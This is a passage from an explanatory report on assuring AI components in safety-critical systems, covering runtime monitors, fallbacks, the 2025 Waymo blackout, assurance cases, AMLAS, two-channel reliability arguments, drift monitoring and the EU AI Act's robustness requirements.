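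A monitor for this alert has to run at the same time as the detector, because if it waited for the detector to process all twelve images, the pilot would get the warning too late. Automatic braking gives the monitor three more seconds. Engineers could combine the alert with automatic braking, warning the pilot first and braking only if the aircraft is about to leave the safe set. The F-16 system works in much the same way.

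Automatic braking also has a cost, because a false detection would then stop the aircraft abruptly.

### Which fallbacks have a safe state to reach

The choice of fallback depends mainly on whether the system can reach a safe state and stay in it.

| Fallback | When it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still is safe | The aircraft halts before the sign | A stopped vehicle can block others |
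| Degrade | A less demanding version of the task is safe | The aircraft slows down in fog | Engineers must know how far to degrade |
| Use a simpler model | The task cannot stop, but a better understood method exists | The forecaster uses a physics-based model | The simpler model is often less accurate |
| Hand over to a person | The person has the time, the information and the skill | The radiologist reads the X-ray unaided | People can be slow, overloaded or inexperienced |
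| None | Nothing can prevent harm any longer | The aircraft is 10 metres from the sign at 30 knots | The system must avoid getting into this state |

Continuing in a degraded mode is often better than stopping operation. If fog lets the detector read signs only from 50 metres, the aircraft can't stop in time at 30 knots, but it can at about 19 knots, with the same 1.2 seconds for detection and three seconds for the pilot.

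If no fallback exists for a situation, either the component itself must meet the safety objective or engineers must exclude that situation from its operational design domain.

### Cars that stop in traffic

Driverless taxis usually stop when they are unsure. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but an uncertain car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The worker advises the car but does not drive it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

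In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops for ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be a count of stops because there were only 829 cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

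The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), describes the effect on everyone else. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation fire. City records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the city believes its staff were too busy to record many others.

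Stopping at a dark junction protects the passengers and anyone crossing in front of the car, but it may delay an ambulance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime assurance mostly checks for immediate dangers such as collisions, and not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. In San Francisco, the system also needed to check whether a stopped car was in someone's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

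A stopped car does not stay safe indefinitely either. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymos ran out of battery during holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams.

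Experts disagree about the remedy. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), the engineer Missy Cummings calls for regulation of remote operations and for backup staff in a catastrophe. In *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* (CBS News), the engineering professor Billy Riggs says that less human involvement would be safer and that the cars could have pulled over by themselves.

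Waymo has moved part of the way towards Riggs's position. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests to staff for help. It also leaves more decisions to the cars in an unusual situation. The 7,000 crossings are useful evidence that the cars can handle these decisions. If every crossing had been safe, independent and without human help, they would show a failure rate below about 4 in 10,000. But many were not independent, because they took place at the same junctions on the same evening, and some involved human help.

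### Returning to a physics-based forecast

A forecasting system cannot safely stop, because people would take the lack of a warning to mean that no storm is coming. The natural fallback is a physics-based model, which calculates the weather from equations of motion and heat and does not need examples of similar storms.

Even the leading physics-based ensemble predicts a cyclone's position less accurately than the AI model that Alet and colleagues built. Five days ahead, a circle whose radius is the ensemble's average position error covers 2.6 times the area of the same circle for the AI model. A forecaster who fell back on the physics-based model for every strong storm would have to warn many more people unnecessarily.

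The forecaster also has to know when to switch, and the FourCastNet models trained without strong storms gave no sign that their forecasts were wrong. Forecasters can run the AI and physics-based models every time and compare them. If the physics-based model predicts a much stronger storm, they can use its winds for the warning and keep the AI model's track, since the FourCastNet models still predicted tracks well. Replacing only the doubtful part of an output keeps more of the component's value than discarding all of it.

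The two models are not fully independent, because both start from an estimate of the present weather. If observations around the storm are missing, both may begin with a storm that is too weak.

### People as the fallback

Safety arguments often assume that a person will take over within a fixed time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 29 metres in 1.9 seconds and almost 400 metres in 25.7 seconds. These times do not apply directly to taxiing, because people react faster when they see danger and a taxiing pilot is already controlling the aircraft. The spread matters more than any one figure, because a fallback designed around the average reaction time fails for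 everyone slower.

People also tend to accept the machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. Radiologists are therefore much less likely to catch a confident wrong answer than their unaided accuracy suggests. When a classifier abstains, it should also withhold its best guess so that it doesn't influence how the radiologist reads the image.

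Using AI may also weaken the skill that the fallback depends on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Hospitals could protect against the loss by having doctors do some examinations unaided, which would also measure how good the fallback is.

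Practice does not solve the problem with a rare disease, because the radiologist may never have learned to recognise it. Suppose a classifier refers 1,000 difficult X-rays, of which ten show a rare disease. If radiologists read 95% of the ordinary ones correctly and 40% of the rare ones, their overall accuracy is about 94.5%, but they miss six of the ten patients with the rare disease. These patients need a further fallback, such as a specialist centre that sees cases from many hospitals. Referral there may take days, which is acceptable for a slow-growing tumour but not for a collapsed lung.

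Remote staff are also few relative to the number of cars they support. Waymo said at the city's hearing that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help its entire fleet, CBS News reports. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail, or about 36 for each person.

### Events that trigger every fallback at once

Seventy people can be plenty on a normal day but far too few in a blackout. Suppose each request takes a minute to answer and all 70 people help only the 829 cars in the affected area. The table gives rough averages for three invented request rates.

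| Each car needs help after driving for | Cars standing still at any moment | Time each stop lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 39 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 129 | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 479 | 7 minutes |

Halving the interval from ten minutes to five nearly quadruples the number of stationary cars, because the staff are already at full capacity. A small trial would not show this. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks when its fleet was small and found them effective in smaller outages.

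The blackout also disabled several backups at once. It darkened the traffic signals, which made the cars uncertain, and the resulting congestion slowed everyone. Waymo's facilities lost power, so the company began recalling cars at about 3 p.m., two hours before requests surged. CBS News reports that mobile service failed too, although Waymo's filing mentions only the volume of requests. Emergency dispatchers, who received about 40% more calls than on an average day, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Police and firefighters became the last fallback on one of their busiest days of the year. SFCTA reports that the city and Waymo now agree that the company relies too much on first responders.

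Identical software adds to the problem because every car in a fleet tends to hesitate at the same things. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) note in *GURU* that the main concern with identical software in nuclear plants is a fault shared by every copy, and that the established defence is a backup with a different design.

In the other cases too, a single cause can make the AI component and its fallback fail together. Fog can blind the runway camera, a camera-based monitor and the pilot at once. A record storm can fall outside both the AI model's training data and the forecaster's experience, and can also cut the power and phone lines that carry the warning. With a rare disease, the shortage of examples affects the classifier, the monitor and the radiologist.

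Engineers can look for a fallback that is unaffected by the event that triggers it. In fog, an airport chart, satellite navigation and a lower speed limit still work. Engineers can also test fallbacks under the conditions that trigger them. SFMTA wants operators to rehearse emergencies with city agencies and to update their plans as their fleets grow.

Timing matters for a fleet as it does for one aircraft. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge in requests began. The city received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., while cars were still trying to leave jammed streets. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can begin withdrawing cars before the roads jam.

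## Building the argument that the whole system is safe enough

Engineers who have tested a component, attached a monitor and chosen a fallback still have to show that the combination is safe. They set out the reasoning in an assurance case, called a safety case when it deals only with safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the parts of an assurance case. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument connects the two in steps, each deriving a larger claim from smaller ones or from evidence.

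An invented case for the runway alert might begin like this:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The alert fails on at most 2 in 10,000 approaches to a No Entry sign | The three subclaims below |
| Context | Listed airports, visibility above 300 metres, detector version 3 | Design documents |
| Argument | An alert fails only if the detector misses the sign and then either the monitor misses the failure or the crew responds too late | Fault tree |
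| Subclaim | The detector fails on at most 13 in 10,000 approaches | Recordings of complete approaches |
| Subclaim | The monitor misses at most 10% of those failures | The failures in the recordings |
| Subclaim | The crew responds too late to at most 5% of alarms | Trials in a flight simulator |
| Assumption | The airport chart is up to date | Chart supplier's procedures |

The subclaims combine to just under 2 failures in 10,000 approaches. Because each step is written down, a critic can challenge it separately, for example by pointing out that pilots in a simulator know they are being watched and may react faster than pilots at the end of a long flight. If engineers retrain the detector, it will not match the version in the context row, and the evidence for the first two subclaims will no longer apply.

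Engineers usually draw a larger case as a tree in a standard notation called Goal Structuring Notation. They also reuse patterns, which are arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument can be dangerous in a system it does not fit.

Adelard identifies three claims that can justify using an AI component: the system tolerates the component's failures, other parts stop those failures from causing harm, or the component removes more risk than it adds. A single safety case may use all three for different hazards. The first claim is rarely enough. If every output within fixed limits is safe, a random number generator with the same limits would be safe too, so engineers also have to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

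The runway alert relies on the second claim. A hospital may prefer the third and argue that radiologists find more disease with the classifier than without it. But that can be true on average and false for a rare disease, so the hospital has to show it separately for each disease that matters.

### AMLAS, a method for learned components

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It gives developers a process to follow while they build a learned component, and an argument pattern to fill in at each stage. Paterson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car.

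| Stage | What developers have to justify | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the system needs from the component | Detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of video frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | What the model must achieve | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 across listed weather, light and sign conditions |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Images for every workable combination of the listed conditions |
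| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method | Keep a log of decisions and weigh missed signs against false detections |
| 5. Verification | That the model works on data its developers have not used | Test at the extremes of each condition |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still meets its requirements inside the real system | Integrate the model and test the result |

Developers often have to return to earlier steps. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, they may need to revise the requirement or collect more images.

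A detector can meet the stage 2 requirement and still fail the 95% requirement from stage 1, because mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed outlines in one score. For example, a detector that finds 92% of signs, outlines them perfectly and makes no false detections scores 0.92, which is enough for stage 2. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the score they choose satisfies the original requirements, but this example suggests keeping a separate limit on missed signs as well.

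Stage 3 is difficult for low-data applications. The example lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some of these could not occur, but testing every combination with 59 images would take about 100,000 images. When Paterson and colleagues find too few images of heavy rain, they add synthetic ones. The safety case must then also claim that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain would.

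The stage 5 test images deliberately over-represent difficult cases, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. This is a good way to find weaknesses. But the error rate on these images is not the error rate in use, so engineers need a second, representative sample before they can calculate a risk.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that the hazard analysis gave the component the right requirements, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. AMLAS allows less strict requirements where a component that doesn't use machine learning provides a backup, or where a person can step in, as long as the developers account for that person's tendency to accept the machine's answer.

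*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists several newer methods and notes that researchers have applied some of them to other driving software, including the part of Baidu's Apollo that predicts how other road users will move. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for relying on manual work with little tool support. The first criticism matters more for runtime robustness, because a case that ends at deployment does not cover what happens when conditions change afterwards.

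### Assure the component or the guards around it

AMLAS focuses mostly on the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby call this general approach the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers build confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing, fine-tuning and internal safeguards. They call the alternative the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, or guards, that they can assure by conventional means.

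Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective. Testing alone cannot show very low failure rates, so conventional assurance also depends on understanding how a system works inside, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough for that. A guard's task is easier because it only has to check whether the proposed action is safe, not find the best one. Their example is a drone that must stay inside a set area. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is about to leave, so the drone stays inside however badly the AI flies.

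The argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that many guards have to perceive the world, which often requires learning. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification of her between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, and each time failed to predict where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same faulty perception would have approved the car's plans.

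A simple emergency brake that uses no AI avoids this problem but covers few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorts human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead deals with only some of them. Such brakes also act late and abruptly, so they are tolerable only if they act rarely.

A better component can make a crude guard acceptable because it triggers the guard less often. Suppose an automatic brake stops the aircraft whenever the runway sign detector fails, and each flight passes two signs. A detector that fails at one sign in ten would cause a sudden stop about every five flights, while one that fails at 13 in 10,000 would cause one about every 385 flights. Similarly, nuclear plants have a limitation system that intervenes early to avoid a costly emergency shutdown, but the safety argument relies on the shutdown system.

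The dependability perspective is more convincing where engineers can build a guard without learned perception, because the evidence for such a guard does not depend on rare examples. Engineers can build one for the runway alert from the airport chart. The physics-based model gives the storm forecaster only a partial guard. The hospital has no such guard, so it has to rely on its radiologists and on evidence about the classifier itself.

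### Adding up the risk

The formula for the runway monitor and its fallback counted only the component's own errors. A full sum of the risk also counts false alarms, because a fallback can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as when a radiologist rereads an X-ray and overrules a correct finding:

chance of harm per use = e × m + a × f

Here e is the chance that the component is wrong, m is the monitor's miss rate, a is the chance of an alarm (true or false), and f is the chance that the fallback fails after an alarm. The sum treats every error the monitor misses as harmful.

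The table assumes that the component is wrong once in 100 uses and shows harmful events per 10,000 uses.

| Monitor misses | False alarms on correct outputs | Fallback fails | Harm from missed errors | Harm from failed fallbacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of errors | 1% | 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 30% of errors | 1% | 1% | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| 1% of errors | 10% | 1% | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 1% of errors | 1% | 10% | 1 | 20 | 21 |

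With a 1% miss rate, errors slip through once in 10,000 uses. With a 30% miss rate, they slip through 3 times in 1,000.

A monitor can miss few unusual inputs and still miss many of the component's errors. Suppose it flags 99% of unusual inputs but none of the 29% of errors that occur on inputs that look ordinary. It then misses 1% of unusual inputs and about 30% of errors. An engineer who uses the 1% figure to estimate the harm from missed errors will underestimate it about 30-fold.

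The component and its monitor often fail on the same inputs, because some situations are hard for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged them several yards. They doubt that any test set had included a pedestrian in that position, so a second perception system trained separately might have failed too. They see no feasible way to prove that two such systems fail independently. This is another reason to measure m on the component's actual errors. Adelard warns against using a model's own confidence score as a probability in these calculations.

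By the bound for tests without a failure, engineers need to see the monitor catch 59 errors out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate m is below 5%. If the component makes one error in 100 uses, collecting 59 errors takes about 5,900 uses, and someone has to know the right answer each time. A more reliable component makes its monitor harder to check because errors are rarer. The runway detector that fails on 13 in 10,000 approaches would need about 45,000 approaches to produce 59 failures.

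Splitting the risk into factors does not add evidence either. If 5,900 representative uses produce no unflagged error, the same bound puts the rate of unflagged errors below about 5 in 10,000 uses, whatever e and m are. The split helps when engineers can collect errors faster than they occur in use, for example by running the component on stored difficult cases or in altered conditions. But the miss rate they measure this way is valid only if those errors resemble those seen in real use.

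### A second channel that may be perfect

Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two complex programs, as an invented example shows. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each fails once in 1,000 inputs, so multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. But on a hard input both fail one time in 100, which makes one joint failure in 10,000. The general formula is:

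P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each program fails on a particular input. Their covariance, which engineers can rarely estimate, measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around the problem for two-channel systems in which one channel is very simple. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor: a program of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired system. The program is too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults, but the hard-wired system might have none. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if a design fault will never make it fail, and "possibly perfect" if assessors can give a probability that it is perfect.

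Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. If B is perfect, the system works even when A fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design and does not depend on which input arrives. The hard inputs that spoiled the earlier multiplication no longer matter, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

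P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Some faults could still affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these. They suggest plausible figures of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for a failure of A and 1 in 100 for a flaw in B, which give a total of about 2 in 100,000. The total cannot fall below C, however good the channels are.

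The same reasoning covers a monitor that watches a complex component. The rate of missed failures is at most M + F × P_B, where F is the component's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers faults in anything the two share, such as a sensor. The monitor that compares the runway detector's output with the airport chart would be a short program, which makes it a good candidate. With invented figures for the shared faults and the monitor, the sum is:

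| Cause of a failed alert | Calculation | Failures per 10,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| A fault disables both detector and monitor, such as a power failure | Assumed | 1.00 |
| The detector fails and the monitor has a design flaw | 0.0013 × 0.01 | 0.13 |
| The detector fails, the monitor works and the crew responds too late | 0.0013 × 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Total | | 1.78 |

The limit is 2, so the design passes. The remaining margin would disappear if the chart omitted more than about 1.7% of signs.

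This argument does not help when the monitor is learned. A learned monitor will certainly make some errors, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound is the same as with no monitor. It may still catch most failures, but engineers can take credit only for the miss rate they have measured. A conventional monitor that relies on learned outputs, like the drift rule in He and Schumann's system, has a similar weakness even if its code is flawless.

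Even a flawless monitor is only as good as the property it checks. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with a 1997 American Airlines flight in which an A300 stalled and began rolling violently. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as designed, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

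In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer tracked the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should check a property taken from the safety case, such as how the fuel is spread among the tanks. Such a monitor would have given a much earlier warning with few false alarms.

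### What AI-written proofs change

The strongest evidence that a monitor is perfect is a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. These proofs have traditionally taken experts a long time to write, but AI models can now write many of them. Assessors do not have to trust the model, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

This makes simple monitors cheaper to justify but not much safer. In the runway calculation, suppose a proof lowers the probability of a design flaw from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the range Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. The total falls by only about 7%, from 1.78 to 1.65 failures per 10,000 approaches, because the proof does not change the shared faults or the crew's late responses. It also cannot establish that the chart is up to date or that a fast roll means faulty data. Tools that automatically generate monitors from formal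 rules already existed in 2012, so the proof may not have been the main expense for the simplest monitors.

Making proofs easier to produce should help more with monitors too complicated to prove by hand, such as one that allows for slope, surface and aircraft weight when calculating braking distance. Engineers could also repeat a proof each time they change the monitor. But they still need a specification to prove the code against. No one can write an exact definition of how a rare disease looks on an X-ray, so easier proofs do not give the hospital a monitor.

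### Keeping the argument valid in use

An assurance case describes the system and its surroundings when it is written. Later changes can invalidate it, and are often hard to notice because nobody supplies the right answers to check the model against during use. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 works on monitoring deployed models, 36 of them from outside the academic literature, such as company blogs. They explain that engineers often use drift, a change in the data over time, as a stand-in for accuracy.

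Drift takes several forms. In data drift the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In label drift the mix of correct answers changes, as when influenza brings more cases of pneumonia. In concept drift the same input comes to mean something different, as when a new disease causes shadows that used to indicate pneumonia. Engineers can watch for data drift and label drift without knowing the correct answers, but neither check would reveal the new disease if the images and the classifier's answers looked the same as before. Naveed and colleagues also cite a review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring AI performance in healthcare.

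A hospital can get some of the right answers by having radiologists reread a random sample of X-rays, and 300 a month is enough for a useful estimate of the overall error rate. But a disease present in one X-ray in 1,000 would appear in that sample about once every three months, and collecting 59 cases would take 16 years. It is quicker to take patients whose diagnosis a biopsy or a specialist has confirmed and check what the classifier reported on their earlier images. This leaves out patients whose disease nobody recognised, so the classifier will look better than it is.

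Engineers can also watch for near misses, which are more common than failures. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which measure whether the smaller claims supporting a critical claim hold. If the critical claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, a smaller claim might be that it stays at least a metre away from them. Frequent violations by one car suggest a dirty sensor, while violations across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or the safety case.

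For the runway detector, a useful indicator is the number of approaches with seven or fewer detections in twelve images, since six are needed to confirm a sign. If the detector misses 10% of images independently, about 4 approaches in 1,000 should have so few detections, more than 80 times as many as should end in a failed confirmation. If the images fail in pairs, about 16 in 1,000 should. A thousand recorded approaches would probably be enough to show that the misses are not independent, whereas waiting for failed confirmations would take far longer.

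Updating a component by retraining it voids its earlier test results. Adelard adds that engineers may have to repeat the hazard analysis, in case the new tests reveal new kinds of error. An airline that updated its detector every three months would need about 165 new approaches a day to collect 15,000 for each version. It could instead run each new version on stored recordings, if the developers had never used them for training or tuning. Without new test results, an update that fixes a known fault can weaken the safety case, because the new version lacks the old one's long clean record.

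Developers can reduce the need for updates by training a model on a wider range of conditions. Adelard notes that this tends to make the model more resilient to drift but less accurate in the most common conditions.

Some researchers recalculate the risk continuously while the system runs. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do this for their self-parking car because they think assurance fixed at design time can soon become obsolete. Their probabilistic model uses both the current driving conditions and ratings of the evidence in the safety case, such as how suitable the training data were and how thorough the tests were.

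*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following one with a human driver. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and a SafeML monitor compares the colours in each image with those in the training images. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, combines the result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It places the system in one of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the sign reader. In the worst state, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

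An invented calculation shows how such a network responds to an alarm. Suppose the sign reader is wrong on 2% of signs, and the monitor flags 60% of wrong readings and 3% of right ones. After an alarm, the chance that the reading is wrong rises to:

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.29

Without an alarm, it falls to about 0.8%. Slowing down is sensible at 29%, even though the reading is still probably right.

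These figures depend on the exact alarm rule. Arshadizadeh and colleagues give a formula that flags an image when any one of its three colour channels differs significantly from the training data, but they describe it as requiring all three to differ. If each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the first rule could flag up to 3% of ordinary images and the second at most 1%.

Recalculation updates the estimate of the current situation, but not the probabilities behind it. If nobody has measured how often the monitor catches misread signs in fog, the 60% is a guess, and so is the 29% calculated from it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that an assurance case can include live indicators and adjust confidence as they change. But if a problem with a smaller claim casts doubt on a critical one, they hold that the case itself was deficient and that engineers have to repair it.

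## What laws and standards require

An assurance case has to convince someone outside the team that wrote it, usually a regulator applying a law or an assessor checking the system against a technical standard. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but following one is often the easiest way to show a regulator that a system complies with the law. Most rules written specifically for AI components are new, and several are still drafts.

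### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to systems in its own "high-risk" category. An X-ray classifier sold for diagnosis is normally a medical device that an outside body has to assess, so the high-risk rules cover it directly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act reaches civil aviation and cars mainly through those industries' own laws. A bad storm forecast can kill people, but a storm-forecasting model is probably outside the category because it is not among the products or sensitive uses the Act lists.

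Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers, the Act's term for companies that put a system on the market, may meet this duty through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a fallback. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

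The EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rates. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they define in advance, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A provider of a system that detects a rare disease could choose a maximum miss rate of 5% or 30%, but would have to defend the choice to its assessor.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must assess whether they have enough data, identify gaps and work out how to address them. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule for low-data uses. A provider with twelve scans of a disease must record the gap, but the Act doesn't settle whether it may sell the classifier if nobody can fill the gap.

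Article 14 requires human oversight: a person must be able to notice anomalies while the system is running, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The person must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A human fallback needs all these abilities, but Article 14 sets no time limit for using them. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that the authority to overrule a system is also not enough.

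Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's lifetime, following a written plan. This post-market monitoring can reveal a decline in performance over months, but the article does not require a runtime monitor that raises an alarm about an individual input, such as a single X-ray.

Who checks compliance with the EU AI Act depends on the system. The maker of an X-ray classifier needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products. Providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring software, assess their own systems.

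### Postponed dates and late standards

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and to their safety components.

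The main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission has accepted. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the AI standards by 30 April 2025. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began. But the new dates are fixed, as Legal 500 points out, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

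The Act will cover a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards, though the exemption is narrower for systems that public authorities use. This could discourage useful maintenance. If retraining counts as a significant change, the supplier of an old X-ray classifier has a legal reason not to retrain it when new scanners make it less accurate.

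The Omnibus also took machinery out of the directly applicable rules, with the stated aim of avoiding duplicate rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person. The separate Machinery Regulation currently has no equivalent rules on AI, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add safeguards for such systems to it.

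### What the robustness terms leave open

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 is too vague for engineers to apply. It requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, which seems to set a lower bar than its other requirement, that systems be "as resilient as possible". They reconcile the two by reading "as resilient as possible" as the specific meaning of "appropriate" for robustness. Other articles make this requirement less strict, since providers must take account of the state of the art and may accept some remaining risk. The required level changes as technology improves, so providers have to keep reassessing it.

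The Act doesn't define "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that engineers could measure it by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, but acknowledge that nobody has settled how much variation is acceptable. Low variation alone is not enough, because a classifier that misses half of all tumours every month also has low variation.

The choice of accuracy measure may matter most for rare conditions. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered data, so a provider can make a model look robust by choosing a measure that hardly changes. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of cases of a disease that appears in one X-ray in 1,000, and a new scanner cuts this to 20%. All else equal, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points. The Act partly guards against this by also requiring providers to document accuracy for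 the specific groups of people they intend the system to be used on. It is unclear whether patients with one rare disease count as such a group.

Nolte and colleagues note that the EU AI Act regulates whole systems, while most research concerns models. They read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. Combining them is the hard part because components that do well in separate tests can still fail together.

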